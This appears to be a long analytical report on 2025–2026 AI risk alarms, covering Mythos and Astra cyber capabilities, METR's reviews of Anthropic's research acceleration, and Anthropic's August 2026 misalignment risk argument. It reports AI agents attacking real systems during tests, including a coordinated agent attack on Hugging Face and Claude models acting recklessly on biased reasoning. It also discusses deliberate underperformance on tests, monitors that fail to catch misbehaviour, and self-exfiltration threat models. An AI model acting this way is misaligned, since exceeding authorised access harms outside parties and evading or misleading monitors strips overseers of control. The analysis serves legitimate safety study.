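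Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and the restriction made this hard to check. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model or see how much humans had helped it. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin put the chance that they had been at 50%. The blogger TheZvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, did not think Mythos had broken the trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but still thought it had crossed a dangerous threshold and needed to be restricted.

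In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which separates exploiting known flaws from finding new ones, two skills the debate had often conflated. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its practical benefit for finding new flaws was unclear, because Glasswing's members had reported many more flaws than before but had also spent much more on looking for them.

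The sceptics' best evidence was GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and whose release had not led to a catastrophe. Comparing a restricted model with an unrestricted one is useful, but this evidence is weak, partly because GPT-5.5 was behind Mythos Preview on the skill that had improved most. Also, by the same calculation as for aircraft fires, three months without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one catastrophe a month.

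Anthropic relaxed the restriction on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had given defenders a head start of about two months.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for its Astra model's cyberattack capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day that the company would slow Astra's development. In its own documents, OpenAI confirms a pause in training but does not attribute it to the rating alone. Shortly before, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)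 for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold on 18 August because they did not yet meet the new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

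Astra had solved every problem in a public hacking test, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into its training data. Staff therefore built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and while taking it Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These follow-up tests were more informative than the perfect score, because leaked answers could not explain the discovery of unknown flaws. By December 2026 a version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to the public.

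### Whether the alarms were true

The table gives the companies' own judgements of whether each model had reached the level they feared.

| Alarm | Company's judgement |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biological weapons | Undecided at release |
| ChatGPT agent, biological weapons | No definitive evidence at release |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, biological and similar weapons | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, cyberattacks | Not reached |
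| Astra, cyberattacks | Reached |

OpenAI kept its biological safeguards for later models. It again had no definitive evidence when it treated GPT-5 as High, and its *GPT-5.6 August update* shows that it still applied the rating in August 2026. Keeping the rating does not show that the alarm was correct, because a cautious company would keep the safeguards while the question remained open.

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran a trial that could be read as evidence that the alarm was false. People with scientific training outside biology took two quizzes about making dangerous biological agents. The average score on one quiz was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. OpenAI tested whether the benefit was larger than 0.6 standard deviations and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Failing to find a large effect often proves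 little, but these p-values are so high that testing whether the benefit was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations would give 0.05 and 0.01. The true benefit was therefore probably below that threshold.

However, the participants used the product with its safeguards on, so either a harmless model or a dangerous one with good safeguards would have produced this result. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its planning trial, which made it better suited to measuring the danger of the model itself, although the trial was much smaller and tested only written plans.

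The most direct evidence would come from a large trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, some using a model without safeguards and others using only the internet. Google DeepMind considered early results from a randomised trial of this general kind, run by Panoplia Laboratories with several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a trial would measure how much a model helps a willing participant, but not how many people would attempt an attack. Misuse reports could help estimate that number if developers published how often their monitors stopped someone who appeared to be serious.

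Under the break-even rule, whether an alarm is true may not matter much for the cheaper safeguards. Suppose classifiers cost a developer $100 million a year and would avert a $20 billion loss if the model is dangerous. They are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.5%, and a company that says it cannot rule out danger presumably puts the chance higher than that. If withholding the model altogether costs $2 billion in lost sales and averts the same loss, the break-even chance is 10%. Whether an alarm is true therefore matters much more for a decision like the one on Mythos than for the classifiers on Opus 4.

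### Too early or too late

The argument that these alarms were premature rests on Google withdrawing its suspicion about Deep Think, the doubts about Mythos, and the burden on legitimate users. Biologists are most likely to set off a biological filter by mistake. In OpenAI's tests, 16 specialists with relevant doctorates reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent seemed too cautious about safe topics.

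Sceptics can also argue that a frightening announcement advertises a product, so a company raising an alarm about its own model is a weaker reason to take the alarm seriously. This objection applies most to Mythos, which Anthropic presented as exceptionally powerful. It applies less to Opus 4, because Anthropic published a score on the safe side of its own threshold and accepted extra costs anyway.

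Other critics think the companies acted too late. IAPS argues that models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, its highest level, so the agents responsible were below that level. The incident was far from the catastrophe that the threshold is meant to prevent, but it showed that a model below Critical could do unauthorised damage.

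Anthropic set its threshold on a multiple-choice virology test at the experts' average score, 22.1%. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that threshold while on sale with weaker protections, and Anthropic treated the test as saturated. The decision was defensible, since answering exam questions doesn't necessarily mean a model can help in a laboratory. But a developer that retires a test once models pass it needs a harder one ready to keep a threshold in place.

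The companies also decided for themselves when to act. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published as Anthropic activated its stricter protections, accuses the company of retreating from earlier promises and notes that no binding American rules required it to keep them. OpenAI's safety advisers could only recommend safeguards for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders reject their advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

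## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, 2026

The alarms of 2025 and 2026 mostly concerned what outsiders could do with a model. Anthropic also watches for the danger that models used inside the company will speed up the research that produces their successors. It has warned investors that, as Claude does more of this work, people may struggle to understand and control parts of it. METR published reviews of Anthropic's reasoning about this danger in the spring and again in November 2026. For the second review, METR's staff could study non-public internal data.

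### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic revised its policy several times in 2026, and the latest version took effect on 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect as much progress across models in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline rate. In the second case, it must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

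The policy uses two baselines: the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and the progress it would expect now without that help. The measured speedup can depend on which baseline is used. Suppose progress is twice the first baseline, but a fifth of the increase came from extra staff and computing power. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times the first baseline, so AI has multiplied it by only 2 / 1.2 = 1.67.

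Doubling the pace of progress also requires much more than doubling the speed at which researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic. The estimate starts from the two sources of a model's capabilities:

capabilities = training compute × efficiency of the methods

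The growth rates of the two factors add together. Suppose compute contributes c to each year's progress and better methods contribute m. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, methods must contribute 2(c + m) − c, or 2m + c. Methods must therefore improve 2 + c/m times as fast as before. That is 3 times as fast if compute and methods used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if methods contributed two-thirds of the progress.

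Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, making discoveries k times as fast with the same compute takes k² times as much labour. Cotra takes k to be 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because the easiest ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. By Cotra's calculation, a twelvefold speedup in individual work is compatible with overall progress being only twice as fast.

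### February: a survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Claude model posed very little risk of catastrophe. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

Anthropic had tests of how well a model does such work by itself, but most were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to separate stronger models from weaker ones. A low score on an easy test is reassuring, but harmless and dangerous models can both score high. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

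METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey, whose most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

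One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one and expected the company to correct the report.

METR's most serious objection to the survey was that its lowest answer covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and the survey would have looked unanimous. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

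The follow-ups could also have biased the result, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose that 8 of the 16 thought the threshold was met and 8 thought it was not, but 3 people in each group misread the question and gave the wrong answer. The first count would be 8 yes and 8 no. Following up only with those who answered yes would correct 3 of the 6 mistakes, changing the count to 5 yes and 11 no. METR considered this a minor issue because it saw no sign, in the summaries it read, that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it questioned.

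The survey's wording had the same slant. Its title mentioned the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because its trials with software developers had shown that this is hard.

Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields, on the assumption that models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, for example by doing all the programming, running the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose the direction.

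METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had privately shared further evidence, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made, but METR also had to rely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

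A calculation with invented numbers shows how a poor argument can have a correct conclusion. Suppose the chance that a model like this is dangerous is 5% before considering any evidence. The survey would be reassuring for 95% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones, so a reassuring result lowers the chance only to 3.7%. Months of public use would produce no worrying reports for 95% of safe models but only 10% of dangerous ones, so the absence of such reports lowers the chance further, to 0.4%. The conclusion is right in this example, but almost all the support for it comes from evidence the argument left out.

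METR graded the reasoning and the conclusion separately. A reader who saw only the conclusion might trust the same kind of survey about the next model, when the answer could be different. Readers might also decide from the reasoning alone that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but a weak argument for safety is evidence of danger only if a safe model would usually have had a better one. A developer deciding whether to release a model still needs an argument that is good enough by itself, because it cannot wait for months of public use.

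### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The contents list of *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for automated AI research and a long argument that the risk from misaligned models is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests were saturated.

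The company now had other evidence about the pace of its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its main software. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it thought its models were a key reason the faster trend had continued.

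The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

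METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it.

These judgements are consistent with one another. If the 1.97 was about as uncertain as a similar estimate METR made in November, which had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be a little under one half. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance further. "Less than 2" may well have been true, but readers of the public version could not tell whether Anthropic was at 1.2 or 1.97, and those figures call for very different preparations.

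### How a benchmark index measures pace

To compare progress over several years, researchers need a scale that keeps working as individual tests become saturated. The Epoch Capabilities Index, designed by Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score for each model, and Anthropic has its own version. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, explains that both use item response theory, a technique for placing models and tests on a common scale. In its simplest form:

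chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On 50 tasks of equal difficulty, a model one unit below that difficulty would solve about 13, and a model one unit above it would solve about 37. Two models 3 and 5 units above it would solve about 48 and 50. The gap in ability is two units in both cases, but the second pair's scores barely differ because the test is nearly saturated. The index can still separate those two models if they have also taken harder tests, and it does not require every model to take every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

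To look for a change of pace, analysts plot models' scores by date and fit a line with one bend:

before the bend: score = a + b × time

after the bend: score = score at the bend + d × time since the bend

The acceleration is d / b. If scores rose by 15 points a year before the bend and 30 points a year after it, the rate of progress has doubled.

The bend is an assumption about the shape of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also considers a single straight line and several curves, and uses a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justify a bend. A sudden jump can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, a new kind of model adds 6 points at once, and scores then keep rising by 15 a year. If the second line must start where the first ends, the best fit to the next year's scores has a slope of 24 points a year, an apparent 1.6-fold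 acceleration. With two years of scores after the jump, the slope falls to 19.5 and the apparent acceleration to 1.3-fold. The mistake would eventually become clear with more data, but only after the company has to decide.

The scale is another source of error. Ability has no fixed unit, so an analyst has to assume how difficulty is distributed among the tasks. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the analyst assumes, recent models have improved less than their scores suggest, and some of the apparent acceleration comes from the scale.

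### METR's estimate in November

From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigators took no payment from Anthropic, interviewed about 15 of its staff and studied internal records of test scores, computing power and staffing. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models.

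The table gives the pace of progress since October 2025 relative to the earlier rate.

| Basis of METR's estimate | Relative pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

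The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not account for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, which is why the second row is wider. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the results alone give little reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.3.

METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case the pooled figure is probably the misleading one. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change. Anthropic's research could have sped up under any of these possibilities, but the first and last would put the true acceleration further below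 2.

Evidence from unreleased models pointed the other way. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. Including the internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) posted redrawn versions of METR's graph on LessWrong. In one version, which left out Anthropic's Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the points quite well.

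METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If METR's central estimates are right, Anthropic's pace was twice its earlier pace but only 1.67 times what it would have been without AI. Cotra uses the first comparison and concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

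Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. This matters for research, where choosing a worthwhile experiment can be harder than running it. Still, the index indicated the acceleration better than some informed expectations did. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a large one either.

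### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's February review but didn't, and it made no redactions. For the November investigation, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact non-public information and did so extensively. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. The redacted material included forecasts of how future models would score.

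Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were also commercially sensitive. McCandlish shared many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR likewise found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers in both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

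Confidentiality is partly justified, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could spread the danger that the threshold is meant to catch. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell why the company removed any given passage. METR said that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". They do at least know that METR took no payment and published a conclusion less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own in August. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report, which would let more people check the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

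### The announcement of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its investor filings show how its position changed. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold.

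Anthropic wrote that the determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not rest on what the company had observed from current models. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

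Counting expectations makes sense because much of the evidence, as Anthropic acknowledges, comes from lagging indicators. The benchmark index is one of them. On METR's graph, scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15. If the rate doubles from 15 to 30, the gap between new models and the old trend grows by only 1.25 points a month. If models ordinarily land within 3 points of the trend, it would take nearly two and a half months for a new one to be clearly outside that range, and the research that produced it would be older still. A company that waited for several such models could be half a year late.

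However, an alarm based on expectations is harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Without a date and a figure, nobody can later judge whether the alarm was correct. Anthropic could fix this without revealing its methods, for example by publishing the index score it expects its best model to reach by a given month.

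The August argument and the November announcement also addressed slightly different questions. In August, Anthropic described acceleration it could already measure, and METR could compare that description with the private data. In November, Anthropic based its decision on what it expected next. The change does not show that its researchers had been wrong about July. The estimate behind the statement that the pace had not yet doubled was 1.97, so the statement could quickly go out of date.

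The policy describes plans for a company past this threshold to record all critical AI development work and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. In the filing that announced the threshold had been met, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

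## Anthropic's August 2026 argument that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. This argument is more formal than the one about the pace of research. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Readers of the report already had several plain warnings, because in the weeks before it came out, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had each disclosed that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had attacked real computer systems during tests.

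### What counts as misalignment

Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a single computation inside a model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the definition, which has two conditions:

- A reasonable person who fully understood the computation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave.
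- The computation influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

The definition doesn't require anyone to be able to see the computation. Under it, a model that schemes while writing harmless code is misaligned, but one that makes an honest mistake is not. Mowshowitz likes the definition but repeats a point from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, that a model can be merely careless and still set up other agents that turn out misaligned. No current test directly measures what the definition describes, so Anthropic has to infer it, mostly from behaviour.

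The report considers eight ways in which misalignment could contribute to a catastrophe:

1. The model quietly does poor work on safety research in general.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants hidden weaknesses in code for later misaligned models to use.
4. It corrupts the data that will train later models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and runs independently.
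6. It keeps running inside the company without permission.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covered only the first six for the earlier Mythos Preview. It left out harm through outside use because the model was not on general sale.

### Eight claims

Anthropic calls a form of misalignment "known" if it has reason to think that the form probably exists. It divides unknown misalignment into two kinds. The pervasive kind appears across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. The context-dependent kind appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each of these three categories Anthropic multiplies three quantities, and then it adds up the results:

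risk = Σ (probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented)

As Mowshowitz points out, this is true by definition, and it helps only if someone can estimate the quantities. Anthropic estimates them with words such as "unlikely" and "low". The table puts Anthropic's eight claims in plain language. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence Anthropic offers for each one.

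| | Claim | Relies on Claim 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably do not have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get round the company's oversight on purpose | |
| 2 | The misalignment already seen will probably do little catastrophic harm | Yes |
| 3 | Severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Yes |
| 4 | Unnoticed context-dependent misalignment will probably do little catastrophic harm | Yes |
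| 5 | Staff would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Yes |
| 6 | They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from unnoticed pervasive misalignment | Yes |
| 7 | The eight pathways cover enough of the danger | Very little |
| 8 | The risk that somebody makes a model misaligned on purpose is low | Partly |

Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3. It has seen no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, the bad behaviour was easy to see. Anthropic also thinks its training is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment without anyone noticing, and it found no sign of it in its pre-release assessment. Its reasons for Claim 4 are similar but weaker, because rare behaviour is harder to find.

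The comparison with earlier models is also weaker evidence when a new model is much more capable. Anthropic conceded this in April, when it gave the comparison less weight for Mythos Preview than for previous releases.

### What happens if Claim 1 is false

Most of these reasons rely on the fact that Anthropic looked for severe misalignment and did not find it. That is good evidence only if the search would have found it. If the chance of pervasive misalignment is 2% before anyone looks, and oversight would reveal it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.1%. If the model can hide its misalignment well enough that oversight would reveal it only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only from 2% to 1.8%.

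A model that can hide is also harder to stop, so more than one factor in the product rises. The numbers in the next table are invented, and harm is measured as a share of a full catastrophe. Each cell lists probability, harm and share not prevented, in that order.

| Misalignment | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.05% × 10% = 0.005% | 100% × 0.05% × 50% = 0.025% |
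| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% × 50% × 40% = 0.020% | 1.8% × 50% × 90% = 0.810% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 2% × 2% × 20% = 0.008% | 5% × 2% × 60% = 0.060% |
| **Total** | 0.033% | 0.895% |

The total is 27 times as high if Claim 1 is false. On these numbers, if Claim 1 has more than about a 3.6% chance of being false, that possibility accounts for most of the overall risk. Anthropic says only that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely", and it acknowledges that many of the other claims would also fail if Claim 1 did. Further work on Claim 1 would therefore reduce the uncertainty much more than further work on Claims 2 to 6.

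The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. Mowshowitz notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might do badly on such tests deliberately, but still thinks the claim is probably true for now. Anthropic argued in April that a model able to hide for months would probably have had weaker predecessors that tried to hide and failed, and it had seen no such failures. This argument partly addresses the possibility of deliberate failure, and it works best if ability grows gradually from one model to the next.

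### Catching a model that tries many times

Claim 5 depends on catching misbehaviour in time. For threats that staff could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to try many times, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors are watching, and that staff would notice at least one and stop the rest. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability d, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one of n attempts is

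1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

A monitor that catches only 5% of attempts has a 95% chance of catching at least one in 60. The argument is sound if the attempts are independent, but a model that can tell when it is unobserved could make all 60 then. The argument also fails for harm that takes a single attempt. Anthropic therefore treats irreversible threats separately, mainly the threat of a model copying itself out of the company or running inside it without permission. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping, and sees little reason to expect that the company could limit the damage afterwards.

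Like other warning indicators, the monitors can miss more real problems when they are set to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic's main system has two stages. The second removes common false alarms before researchers read about 50 records a week. According to Mowshowitz, it reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tested cases it also discards most of the real alarms.

Suppose the first stage flags 20 real cases and 37,000 false ones in a week, and the second keeps 8 of the real cases and 200 of the false ones. Researchers who read 50 of those 208 at random would see about two of the original 20 real cases. That would be enough to expose a model that misbehaves every week, but they would probably miss a single incident.

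### The incidents of 2026

The warning indicators were much simpler than Anthropic's argument. During tests, models had attacked systems belonging to outsiders, and anyone could see that this was a bad sign without a theory of misalignment.

| Incident | Public when the report came out on 14 August? | What came to light later |
|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins by Claude models during Anthropic's own hacking tests | Yes, since 30 July | Anthropic withdrew its first explanation |
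| Unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a July test at the AI Security Institute | Yes, since 4 August | The institute and Anthropic analysed the records |
| Attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing | Yes | Investigators published the scale of it around the start of September |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January | No | Anthropic discovered it in August and disclosed it afterwards |

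The attack on Hugging Face was by far the largest. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The two organisations estimated that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents coordinated but also came into conflict. OpenAI's inquiry found that the agents had acted as a "collective", according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

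The attack, which Anthropic's report took into account, made the company less confident in the comparison with deliberately misaligned models, whose bad behaviour had been easy to spot. The report gave less attention to the AI Security Institute's incident because Anthropic had not yet studied the records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, whereas in Anthropic's own tests the access was a mistake.

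Anthropic's first account of its own incidents, in July, played them down as closer to operational failures. An outside company had built the tests and accidentally left them connected to the internet, and Claude had written that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic, points out that Anthropic wrote to Congress in similar terms and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

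Anthropic tested the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the target was simulated. Researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. If the explanation were right, clearer signs that the target was real should have stopped the attack. Anthropic found that these signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuit of its task.

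Of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission. The other, an internal research model, stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

The fourth incident is the hardest to reconcile with Claim 5. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed another set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, so a break-in from January had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then ran an automated search of about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

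This is fairly strong evidence that no similar break-in remains hidden in those records, although the reviewer was an AI model. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood found that AI agents analysing the records repeatedly left out evidence and were overconfident.

Anthropic also tested whether its current protections would have caught the three earlier incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they relied on its reasoning that nothing it touched was real.

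Claim 1 does not cover this kind of failure well because it concerns a model's ability to undermine oversight on purpose, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to evade oversight or conceal what it had done. But if a model's biased reasoning also misleads the monitor, staff see no warning, just as if the model had deceived them deliberately. The absence of warnings could therefore be poor evidence even if Claim 1 is true.

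### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had rated this risk in three earlier reports.

| Report | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

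Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that the company's policy might impose later. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting errors in its own training, monitoring, testing and security. It did not think these errors made Mythos Preview dangerous, but said the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable models.

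In August, Anthropic thought its eight claims probably still supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. These crude warning signs did not refute any particular claim, but changing the rating was a reasonable response to evidence that the argument had not accounted for. Mowshowitz adds that the rating could not have been "very low" anyway, because Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

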